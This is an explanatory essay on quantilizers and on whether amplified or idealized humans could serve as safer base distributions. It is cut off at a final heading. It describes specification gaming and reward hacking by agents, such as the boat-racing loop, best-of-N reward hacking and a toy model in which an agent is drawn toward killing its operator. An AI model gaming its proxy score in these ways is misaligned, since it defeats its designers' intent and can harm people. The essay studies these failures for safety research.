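# Can a Better Human Baseline Rescue Quantilizers? Amplified and Idealized Humans as Base Distributions

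## Quantilizers and the problem of rare solutions

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a trusted source, usually a human, might take. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the idea in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers*. The random choice puts a mathematical limit on how much more dangerous the agent can be than the human it draws on. That limit weakens as the agent becomes more selective, and the agent has to be very selective on tasks that humans almost never solve. One possible solution is to use a source that would solve such tasks often, such as a human with far more time, many colleagues or AI assistance.

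### Why not take the best action?

Designers can rarely specify everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a proxy score, an imperfect measure of quality that it uses to rank its options. The proxy may match their wishes quite well for ordinary actions, but it tends to diverge from them for extreme actions, which are the ones that maximizing the score favors.

This already happens in fairly simple systems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. An agent that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew very long legs and fell over, because falling counted as velocity. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the more serious example of an agent that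 tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market.

One obvious fix, telling the system to settle for good enough (which economists call satisficing), still permits extreme actions as long as they meet the threshold. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch (2016) describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and that plan passes. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job. *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on designs that do not try too hard, treats this as the central weakness of satisficing, because the rule does not penalize further optimization.

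### The selection rule

Taylor's quantilizer is defined by a base distribution, a proxy score and a quantile q between 0 and 1. The base distribution assigns a probability to every action, such as the probability that a human in the same position would take it. The proxy score ranks the actions. A q-quantilizer selects the top-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q, then samples one of them in proportion to those probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions a human might conceivably take.

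Suppose, for example, that a shop owner wants fewer complaints and scores each plan by the percentage fall in recorded complaints the following month. The base distribution describes the plans an ordinary shop manager would choose.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the complaints form | 1% | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| Replace the billing system | 4% | 60 | 20% | 80% |
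| Fix the commonest billing error | 15% | 50 | 75% | 0 |
| Hire a second clerk | 10% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Relax the returns policy | 10% | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone unhappy customers | 15% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain the staff | 15% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up clearer signs | 10% | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Send apology letters | 10% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.2, the top three plans hold 1 + 4 + 15 = 20% of the base probability, so exactly those three survive. Dividing each by 0.2 makes the probabilities add up to one again, which gives 5%, 20% and 75%. The average score rises from 27.9 for the human manager to 54.5. (The cut need not fall so neatly. With q = 0.1 it lands inside the third plan, which keeps only 5 of its 15 points, and the probabilities come out at 10%, 40% and 50%.)

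A maximizer would score 100 by deleting the form every time. Suppose deletion does 1,000 units of damage that the score doesn't measure, and the other plans do none. The human manager then causes 10 units of damage on average, the 0.2-quantilizer 50, the 0.05-quantilizer 200, and the maximizer 1,000.

### The guarantee

Those figures follow a general pattern. Write B(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The rule either drops an action, or keeps it and divides its probability by q, or keeps part of it at the boundary. So for every action

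Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q.

The ratio Q(a)/B(a), the density ratio, therefore never exceeds 1/q. Now let h(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning whatever harm the proxy score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected hidden cost of the base distribution) / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the human, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Most of the appeal is that this bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is or which actions incur it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

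Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. The argument uses an adversary who can assign the hidden cost to any actions, provided that the human's average cost stays low. If a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the human would, the adversary can put all the cost on that action and break the bound. Each action's probability therefore can't exceed B(a)/q. The strategy with the highest expected score within those limits gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is quantilizing. The same limits also close the satisficer's loophole, at least partly. As MIRI points out, if a human would almost never respond to a task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, however high that action scores.

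The guarantee is useful only under two conditions. The base distribution must have a low expected hidden cost, because the quantilizer's expected cost can be up to 1/q times as high. That average must also not be low merely because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. Suppose half of a human's actions do 1,000 units of unseen harm and the other half do 1,000 units of unseen good. The average cost is zero, so the bound is also zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer that happens to keep the harmful half has an expected cost of 1,000. Carey states the second condition as a ceiling on the hidden part of the reward.

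Small-scale experiments provide some evidence that quantilizers work as intended. Carey took three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball), arranged each so that the score the agent received differed from what the designer wanted, and trained quantilizers on recordings of human play. In all three, the agent that maximized the score gamed it and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with an agent that just copied the human players, the quantilizers did substantially better only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. For the hopping robot, Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours. People can produce plenty of tolerable behavior on a task like that, so the experiments don't show what happens when hardly any human attempt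 succeeds.

### When solutions are rare

Let p be the solution rate, the probability that a single draw from the base distribution solves the task. Be generous and assume the proxy score puts every solution at the top of the ranking. If q is no larger than p, everything that survives the cut is a solution and the quantilizer always succeeds. If q is larger than p, the survivors are a mixture in which solutions make up a share p/q. So

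probability of success = min(1, p/q).

Reliable success therefore needs q close to p. Let c be the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is catastrophic. The guarantee caps the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe at c/q, which is c/p when q = p.

Suppose c is one in ten million. On an easy task, where humans succeed one time in ten, setting q = 0.1 makes success certain and caps the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. That is ten times the human's own risk, but it may well be acceptable. On a hard task, where humans succeed one time in a million, certain success requires q = 0.000001, which raises the cap to one in ten. If the operators instead left q at 0.1, the cap would stay at one in a million, but the quantilizer would solve the task only about once in a hundred thousand tries.

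Intermediate values of q don't help much. While q is above p, lowering it multiplies the success rate and the catastrophe cap by the same factor, so their ratio stays at the human's p/c. Lowering q below p adds risk without increasing success. If c had been one in a million on the hard task, the cap would have reached 100%, so it would have guaranteed nothing.

The cap c/p is a worst case, and the true risk could be far lower. If disasters were spread evenly through the ranking, selection would leave their share at c no matter how small q became. The cap is reached only when the disasters are among the highest-scoring actions, which depends on the task. A one-in-a-million idea for a chess puzzle is presumably harmless. There is more reason to worry about tasks that involve acting in the world at scale, since money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so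 plans that acquire them will tend to score well.

*The murderous shortcut* is a toy model of that second kind of case. An agent has to place N toy bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, a wobbly one with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability just under 1/2. It can also press a button that kills the operator and also places a brick, but safety training has reduced the chance of this to one in 10^20 per step. The model then keeps only the plans that meet the specification, as a quantilizer with q = p would, and the agent becomes more likely to press the button as the task gets longer. Each step has about an even chance of placing a brick, so the chance that an unfiltered plan succeeds is at most about one in 2^N. At 67 bricks, 2^N is larger than 10^20, so the quantilizer's guarantee no longer rules out pressing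 the button.

Long tasks also cause trouble when an agent quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps at q = 0.1, the agent can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10^10 times more likely than a human would, even though no single step looks unusual. MIRI lists such repeated decisions among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Operators would have to tune q without knowing c or, for a task that nobody has solved, p. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the shop example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the average score from 54.5 to 68 but also quadruples the damage, and the owner can see only the change in score.

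Taylor and her co-authors said the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to find a distribution where a random action from the top 1% will probably solve the task and a random action from the whole distribution is still safe. In the terms used above, p has to be around one in a hundred or more, and c has to be tiny. Unaided humans usually have a reasonably small c, but their p is too low for curing a cancer or settling a deep scientific question in one attempt. *Mild optimization* raises the same worry, since a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes where these are very improbable to begin with.

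### Changing the base distribution

If the base distribution fixes the ratio p/c and no choice of q improves it, the remaining option is to change the distribution. Suppose an improved human solved the hard task one time in ten, while c stayed at one in ten million. The operators could then go back to q = 0.1, and the cap on the probability of catastrophe would drop from one in ten to one in a million.

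The proposal has three forms. The first gives a single human much more time, so that the base distribution is what that person would produce after, say, a thousand years of thought. The second lets a human split a problem into parts and pass them to collaborators or to copies of that human, who may do the same. The best-known version of this is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The third gives the human AI tools, so that the base distribution is what a person with a capable assistant would do.

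## What a better base distribution would have to achieve

H is the ordinary human distribution, with solution rate p and catastrophe rate c. Amplification means any of the three ways of improving the human, and A is the amplified distribution, with rates p' and c'. The earlier arithmetic also applies to A, so when success is certain, the probability of catastrophe is at most c'/p'. An amplified human is a better base only if that ratio is small, and raising p' is not enough by itself to make it small.

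### Three ways amplification could go

On the hard task described earlier, ordinary humans succeed one time in a million and cause a catastrophe one time in ten million. If amplification makes success 100,000 times more likely, its effect on the cap depends on how much it also changes the probability of catastrophe.

| Base distribution | Solution rate | Catastrophe rate | Cap when success is certain |
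|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary humans | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 10% |
| Amplification raises solutions only | 10% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |
| Amplification raises both 100,000-fold | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Amplification raises catastrophes 500,000-fold | 10% | 5% | 50% |

All three amplified humans solve the task one time in ten, so operators who measured only success could not tell them apart.

If catastrophes become more common in the same proportion as solutions, the cap returns to its original value, and the operators are arguably worse off than before. The 10% cap for ordinary humans is only a worst case, whereas 1% of draws from the amplified human are actually disasters, even before any selection.

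There is some reason to expect the two rates to rise together. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post about building quantilizers from language models, points out that a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking the model for an unusually capable person makes both more likely. The post's example is a biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

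This argument rests on what capability makes possible, not on measurement, and it probably doesn't apply equally to every kind of catastrophe. Some catastrophes are accidents, and a person with more time or someone to check their work should cause fewer of them. Others happen because a person wants the wrong thing or doesn't care about side effects, and extra capability makes those worse. Whether c' is higher or lower than c depends on the mix of these two kinds, which nobody knows in advance for a given form of amplification.

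### Why human safety does not carry over

Even if humans rarely cause catastrophes, the fact that A consists of humans does little to establish that A is safe, as a short derivation shows.

Let S be any strategy at all, with S(a) its probability of taking action a and s its probability of solving the task. Add up the probabilities of all the actions that solve it. Under S they come to s, and under H they come to p. If S made every solution less than s/p times as likely as H does, its total would come to less than s, which is a contradiction. So for at least one solution a,

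S(a) / H(a) ≥ s/p.

Any strategy S that always solves the hard task must make some solution at least a million times more likely than an ordinary human would, whether S works by selection, a thousand years of thought or a committee of copies.

Suppose we know only that the hidden harm is low on average under H. Taylor's adversary can put all of that harm on the solution just identified, which might be a cure that causes a worse disease ten years later. The strategy's expected harm is then at least s/p times the human's. An operator can get the same factor by quantilizing H directly with q = p/s. This succeeds with probability s, provided the proxy score ranks solutions at the top, and caps the density ratio at 1/q = s/p. So using A can't improve on quantilizing H as far as the guarantee inherited from ordinary humans goes.

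In the table's example, A makes at least one solution 100,000 times as likely as H does. Quantilizing A at q = 0.1 can multiply that solution's probability by another 10. The combined factor is a million, the same as quantilizing H at q = 0.000001 can produce.

The same comparison can be made in bits. If a person settles every choice by flipping coins, a selector can be described as fixing how some of the coins land. Fixing one coin halves the possibilities, so keeping a fraction q of them takes log2(1/q) bits. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 adds 3.3 bits to a human, and one at q = 0.000001 adds 19.9. With the amplified base, amplification supplies 16.6 of those 19.9 bits and the quantilizer supplies the other 3.3. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that bits are hard to obtain by selection in practice. Each additional bit doubles the number of samples to draw and score, so ten bits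 take about a thousand drafts and twenty take about a million. Producing that many is even harder if every draft is the work of an amplified human.

This shows that belief in a low c' needs its own evidence, not that A is dangerous. For ordinary humans, the evidence is a long record of decisions made by billions of people. An amplified human has no such record, and building one by testing would be slow. Being 95% confident that a failure rate is below some level r takes about 3/r trials without a failure, or 30 million for a rate of one in ten million. There are also many catastrophes that no one should test for by trial. Examining how A arrives at its outputs is a more promising approach.

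### Ordinary steps, extraordinary outputs

Someone who had to multiply two 50-digit numbers by blurting out an answer would almost never be right, since a blind guess at a hundred digits succeeds about one time in 10^100. With paper and a free day, the same person could work through the around 2,500 single-digit multiplications and the additions, and would probably get the right answer if they checked their work. The paper makes the right answer astronomically more likely without making the person any more dangerous.

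An output that no unaided human would produce can come entirely from ordinary steps, and the safety of those steps can be a reason to trust the output. Suppose the process takes T steps, and each step does harm with probability at most e, whatever came before it. The probability that at least one step does harm is then at most Te, a bound that grows linearly with the number of steps.

How much this helps depends on e. If each step were as risky as one of H's complete plans, at one in ten million, then over 10,000 steps c' could be as high as one in a thousand, and with p' at 10% the cap would be 1%. That is better than the 10% from quantilizing H directly, though not by much. But a step such as checking a sum should be far safer than a complete plan. At one in a trillion per step, the same calculation gives a cap of one in ten million.

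The bound holds only if e applies in every situation the process reaches, and a harm rate from ordinary working conditions is weak evidence about steps taken in strange ones. The bound also requires the harm to be attributable to an individual step. A laboratory's purchases might each look unremarkable to the clerk who approves them but together contain the ingredients of a nerve agent.

Some evidence exists on whether error rates stay constant over a long process, but it concerns mistakes by language models, not harm by people. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time, but when they answered without first reasoning in writing, even the best had less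 than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models' own earlier errors were part of the cause. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further with more planted errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. We therefore can't assume a constant error rate, but it may be achievable.

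Even a constant error rate can make solutions rare under p'. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a process that gets each step right with a fixed probability and never corrects itself has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(accuracy) steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Long chains of ordinary steps therefore make solutions common only if the steps are extremely reliable or the process catches its own mistakes.

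In practice A would often be a model that imitates the amplified human, which adds another source of drift. A small early deviation takes the imitator into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it imitates less well and so deviates further. In the older analysis, the number of demonstrations required for a given level of performance grows with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a better training objective makes this growth linear for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. They also proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for an expert whose choices are partly random, as a human base distribution's are. Growth can still be linear if mistakes are recoverable, but a catastrophe presumably isn't.

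*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related problem that more careful training would not remove. In an unfamiliar setting, an imitator doesn't know enough to rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it has to give them meaningful probability, which an optimizer can then exploit. The relevant c' is the imitator's, which can be higher than the person's.

Some proposals build A by selecting at every step instead of taking ordinary steps. Even very gentle selection then compounds, as described earlier, and can make a particular sequence of T steps up to q^(−T) times likelier than it would be for a human. Discarding only the worst tenth of the options at each step (q = 0.9) gives a factor of about 38,000 after 100 steps. If a single step causes the harm, each step's risk rises by a factor of at most 1/q, so the total risk stays below Te/q. But when the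 harm comes from a combination of steps, as with the laboratory's purchases, q^(−T) is the only bound available.

### Is there anything left to select?

If there are good grounds for believing that c' is tiny, the quantilizer may be unnecessary. Suppose A solves the task nine times in ten. An operator can then take one draw from A, which is plain imitation, or quantilizing with q = 1. This succeeds 90% of the time at a risk of c', and it needs no proxy score, so it avoids the problem that quantilizers were invented to manage. Selecting the top 90% would raise the success rate to 100% at best.

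But if solutions stay rare under A, the old tradeoff returns. With p' at one in 100,000, certain success requires q = 0.00001, which again multiplies a small risk by as much as 100,000. The proposal depends on amplification working well, but if it works well enough, the quantilizer is redundant.

That leaves a middle range, where A solves the task perhaps 1% to 50% of the time. At p' = 10%, setting q = 0.1 raises the success rate to near certainty and the cap on the probability of catastrophe tenfold. If c' is one in ten million, this is clearly worth doing. Amplification contributed much more by raising p' from one in a million to one in ten, but quantilizing could still make an unreliable system usable.

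Although the encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, a very similar method, best-of-N sampling, is in wide use. A program draws N outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the model, so best-of-10 gives the same cap as a quantilizer at q = 0.1.

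Results on best-of-N support the idea that mild selection from a good base works better than hard selection from a poor one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested it on grade-school mathematics problems with an imperfect scoring model. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. They also proved a limit on every method of this type, however much computing power it uses. The limit depends on the typical error of the score, ε, and on how well the base model covers good answers. If the comparison is with an ideal selector that always returns one of the base's own solutions, and solutions are rare, the limit works out so that in the worst case any method falls short by at least

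ε / (4√p).

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the score's typical error is 0.001, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25 with p at one in a million, but 0.0025 with p' at one in a hundred. This is an argument for amplification even if catastrophes are not a concern, because flaws in the score matter less when good answers are common.

However, ε is the error on outputs from the base distribution, and moving from H to A changes those outputs. A score fitted to ordinary plans may be much less accurate on a more capable planner's plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of best-of-N, which is open to reward hacking when the score is accurate only on typical samples, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any output that looks atypical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a threshold beyond which harder selection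 distorts the output without improving its true quality. Operators working in the middle range would have to find that threshold for A, because the one for H might not apply.

### When to imitate, quantilize or optimize

Carey's 2019 paper treats the choice between drawing from A and selecting from it more formally, by comparing the guarantees of imitation, quantilization and outright optimization. In its model, true performance is the proxy score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The human demonstrations are adequate to within k, meaning that the hidden part averages no worse than −k over them. An adversary chooses the hidden part subject to that condition. The best strategy against this adversary depends on how positive and how negative the hidden part can be.

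| Hidden part | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unlimited, benefit at most M | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − M(1−q)/q |
| Harm at most L, benefit unlimited | Optimize or imitate, whichever is higher | Maximum score − L, or human average score − k |
| Both unlimited | Imitate | Human average score − k |

Say the human's average score is 30, the top tenth averages 50, the maximum is 100, and k is 1. If there are no hidden benefits (M = 0), a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 50 − 10 = 40, against 29 for imitation. Even modest hidden benefits can eliminate this advantage. If they can be as large as 5, the quantilizer's guarantee drops by another 45, to −5, and imitation is the better choice.

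If both harms and benefits can be unlimited, any strategy that departs from imitating the human loses the guarantee. The adversary finds one action that the strategy takes slightly more often than the human and another that it takes slightly less often, then attaches an enormous harm to the first and an enormous benefit to the second, sized so that the human's average stays the same. The strategy's expected performance can then be arbitrarily bad.

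Amplification probably pushes toward this last case. A person who can cure diseases or redesign institutions takes actions with large unscored consequences of both kinds, and MIRI says quantilizers do poorly in some settings where ordinary actions are very good or very bad. If so, the theorems imply that it is better to draw from A without selecting, which is the same conclusion as the redundancy argument. We would still need independent evidence about A, because the guarantee for imitation depends on k, which now has to be small for the amplified human.

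Carey's three game experiments fit the theorems loosely at best. Only video pinball had a guarantee for quantilizers. Its proxy was the game's own score, and the hidden part was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which could never be positive. The hidden part had no such limit in the one-legged hopper and car games, yet quantilizers clearly beat imitation only on the hopper.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey notes that the quantilizers were trained on only a sample of human play, so they could only approximate the distribution they were meant to follow. The top 1% comes to only 38 recordings for the hopper, nine for the car and four for pinball. Demonstrations from an amplified human would take far more resources to collect than recordings of people playing video games, which is another reason to expect that only mild selection would be practical.

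In a blog post the same year, Carey took some comfort that imitation is still safe in theory for fully general tasks, where the hidden consequences have no limit in either direction. Projects that imitate human reasoning, such as emulating a brain or splitting a problem among many people, could rely on that. But Carey thought they would basically yield a system that thinks as a human does, only faster. The multiplication example suggests that this may be less of a limitation than it sounds, since time and paper were enough to make a hopeless task routine. Long multiplication has a known procedure, though, and it is much less clear that curing a cancer breaks down into steps that an ordinary person could take one after another.

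## One human with far more time to think

The simplest form of amplification gives one person more time to think and changes nothing else. That person does all the work, so nobody has to divide a problem like curing cancer into ordinary steps, and only one person needs vetting. The drawback is that we have no data on how a person would think over a thousand years.

### A million years for Bob

In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, sketched a plan for training AI systems to imitate an amplified human. A participant in the discussion that followed restated the idea as a thought experiment. In it, Bob is a smart man we trust to want the best for humanity, and we can copy his brain into software that runs a million times faster. If dangerous AI is a year away, the copy has a million subjective years to work out how to prevent a disaster and tell us what to do. The participant described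 this as overclocking a system we trust but which is too weak to be useful.

Here A is the distribution of plans that Bob might hand over at the end. His plan could vary between runs because small accidents, such as which idea occurs to him first, could change the course of a million years of thought. To quantilize A at q = 0.1, the operators would run him at least ten times and rank the resulting plans.

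The case for using A has three premises: Bob is trustworthy now (c is low), more time makes him much likelier to solve the task (p' is much higher than p), and more time doesn't make him less trustworthy (c' stays close to c). Hubinger accepted roughly this conclusion, holding that what the real Bob would do if amplified is very likely to be both safe and superhuman, but that a model that merely behaves like Bob would not be safe to amplify.

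### Indirect normativity

The idea of relying on a person's much later conclusions predates Bob. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) used it to define a goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values.

The definition starts with a record of how one person behaves and picks out the simplest model that fits the record. It then places this modeled person in a hypothetical setting that is good for thinking, with a very powerful computer, for as long as they need. Their reflection ends in a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. Nobody has to run the reflection. The AI only has to reason about how it would probably turn out, much as we can predict that a thoughtful person would reject a plan to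 poison a city. (If the AI couldn't predict the result without computing it, though, it might use up enormous resources trying.)

Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

A quantilizer requires less of the person than this. An AI that maximizes the resulting utility will exploit any mistake in it, whereas a quantilizer only draws from the plans the person might produce. The task can also be much narrower. If Bob is designing a drug, he doesn't have to settle what a good future looks like, so he could be a good enough base distribution even if he couldn't be trusted as the final authority on values. This helps less in the thought experiment, where the task is to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, because such a plan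 would have to override many people's wishes.

### Trusting Bob to begin with

Most of us know someone we would trust with a great deal, but colleagues, laws and a lack of power limit the damage that person can do. The participant who described Bob thought the difficulty of finding someone trustworthy enough was a very strong objection, though perhaps not fatal if the alternatives were worse.

Bob's record can't settle this. Even if he has lived 20,000 blameless days, or about 55 years, the 3/r rule from earlier lets us conclude only that his failure rate is below one in 6,700 per day. Other people's records also count to the extent that Bob resembles them, but they too cover ordinary days. Bob could also make a disastrous mistake despite having good intentions.

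### What more time can solve

Suppose Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem on any given day, and each day is an independent try. A thousand years contain about 365,000 days, so his chance of success rises to about 31%. Over a million years, he is practically certain to succeed.

However, this kind of success comes from selection, with Bob's own judgment as the proxy score. Suppose that each day he also has a one-in-ten-million chance of coming up with a disastrous plan that looks to him like a solution, and that he stops at the first plan that looks right. After a thousand years, he has about a 30% chance of having found a solution and a 3% chance of having found a disaster. Both chances are about 300,000 times what they were for a single day, so their ratio is unchanged. If disasters look like solutions, more time spent trying one idea after another is therefore no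 safer than quantilizing ordinary humans directly.

Extra time helps Bob more if he uses it to get better at telling good plans from bad ones. Mathematics is probably the best case, because he can check a proof line by line and will accept few false solutions. He has no comparable way to check a plan for reforming an economy, so he could spend centuries refining a theory that is wrong.

Other tasks depend on facts that Bob can't learn by thinking. At a million times normal speed, a one-week laboratory experiment lasts about 19,000 years for him, and in a run that lasts one year in the outside world, he could do only 52 of them in sequence. He could design each one very well and run many side by side, but a five-year drug trial would still take five years.

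Ability may also be a limit. An early reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a village fool would fail at this kind of reflection, and asked how we could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person is above the threshold. Even if Bob is clever enough, he has a human memory. If he writes one page of notes a day and takes two minutes to reread a page, rereading a thousand years of notes would take him about four years of eight-hour days. A million years of notes would take about 4,200 years, and he would forget the beginning long before he reached the end.

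### What a million years could do to Bob

Hardly any evidence supports the third premise. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, and people stay sane and decent partly because others talk to them, contradict them and depend on them. Bob would have none of this unless his designers supplied it.

Even slow drift adds up over such spans. Let d be the chance per year that Bob's values change in a way that makes his eventual plan disastrous, and suppose such changes never reverse. The chance that this happens within T years is

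1 − (1 − d)^T.

If d is one in a thousand, the chance that Bob's values drift reaches about 63% after a thousand years. Keeping that chance to one in ten million would require a d of about one in ten billion over a thousand years, or one in ten trillion over a million years. Nobody could measure rates that low. A constant rate may be too pessimistic, since Bob's values might stabilize and he could spend part of his time guarding against drift. But the rate could also rise as his situation gets stranger.

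Bob might also talk himself into something terrible. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post that took its central idea partly from Christiano's proposal, describes possible futures that are terrible but satisfy all the criteria we would use to judge them. An unconstrained search through possible futures would eventually find some of these, and people who inspected them would be drawn in. Bob's search is much narrower, but he will consider far more ideas than anyone ever has and judge them with the same brain. Suppose one argument in a billion would convince him of something terrible. If he considered ten new arguments a day, he would have about a one-in-7,000 chance of meeting such an argument in 40 years, and a 97% chance in a million years.

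In the discussion of Bob, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly objected to the copying, and expected imperfect imitations to become dangerous well before anything else went wrong. But Yudkowsky added that even a faithful copy would start to break in the limit of "insanely complicated" uses, because the same treatment would break the actual Bob. This seems right if Bob spends a million years alone, but it is much less clear for ten years, and Yudkowsky didn't say where the limit lies.

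Another participant argued, more hopefully, that an AI which imitates humans is at least as safe as the humans it imitates. If it imitates people working on AI safety, it should be at least as likely to succeed as they are, and possibly more likely because it has more time. The participant added that the imitation has to be accurate and the copies have to do the kind of research the actual people would do.

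For an ordinary working week, both conditions could hold. The distribution would then be H, with a density ratio of 1 for every action. A million solitary years would break the second condition, because no researcher works like that. Operators could come closer to meeting it by giving the copies a normal working life of a few decades, with colleagues and weekends, but this would give up nearly all of the extra time. The copies' safety would also depend on how safe humans are. Being "no worse than us" might be good enough for people who would otherwise face the same problem in a hurry, but it isn't a reason to believe that c' is one in ten million.

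### Ideal advisers

If Bob comes back with a plan that his earlier self would have hated, he may have learned something or gone wrong. Philosophers have debated a similar case for decades, because some influential theories define what is good for a person by what an improved version of that person would want. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their situation and reasoned without error. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and many others developed or endorsed accounts of this kind.

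In everyday cases this is common sense. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to contain only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know.

Relying on an idealized adviser is harder to defend when the adviser is very different from the person. Norlin (1995) reviewed two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. One is that the adviser may care about different things. Someone who lacks empathy might be unmoved by advice from an improved self who had to acquire empathy to understand the options. The other is that some choices are between becoming different kinds of people, and an adviser who could fully appreciate every such life would be too adaptable to prefer any of them.

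Norlin replied that Rosati hadn't shown such an adviser to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. Bob after a few extra years is fairly close to the second kind of adviser, so her objections should worry us more as the idealization gets more extreme.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raised further problems. An adviser who has seen a person's possible lives from many perspectives may end up with conflicting opinions. To compare two lives properly, the adviser might have to live both, but living one first would change how the other seems. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives creates other difficulties. An adviser who had got used to something close to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better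 off dead.

Yudkowsky answered these objections in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) He argued that having many voices is not a problem in itself, because a kind of parliament could combine them. He also argued that the "better off dead" verdict probably comes from the human habit of judging gains and losses relative to our current situation and counting losses about twice as much, which a consistent set of values would not do. Finally, he argued that living a life doesn't always make someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him.

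These are reasonable answers for CEV, but they don't help Bob much. They replace the person with a constructed set of values used to assess abstract models of possible lives. What we know about the safety of ordinary people would be even weaker evidence about such a construction.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, tests the same intuitions with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirrored machines, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. Galaxy Joe insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of them is right. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this change brainwashing before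 reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards.

So we would learn little by asking the later Bob whether he is still trustworthy. If he had changed, he would probably approve of the change, and Carlsmith points out that a very wide range of processes would pass this kind of test.

On a narrow task, the operators can avoid some of this dispute, because whether a drug cures the disease doesn't depend on what Bob has come to believe about mirrored machines. They would still have to worry about harms that the trial didn't measure. They could also refuse any plan whose reasons they can't follow. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues for a similar limit on Railton's theory: what a fully informed self could reasonably want us to want depends on what it could reliably convey to us. For Bob, refusing such plans would lower c', but it would also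 lower p', because it would discard any solution that takes a million years to understand.

### Choosing what to idealize

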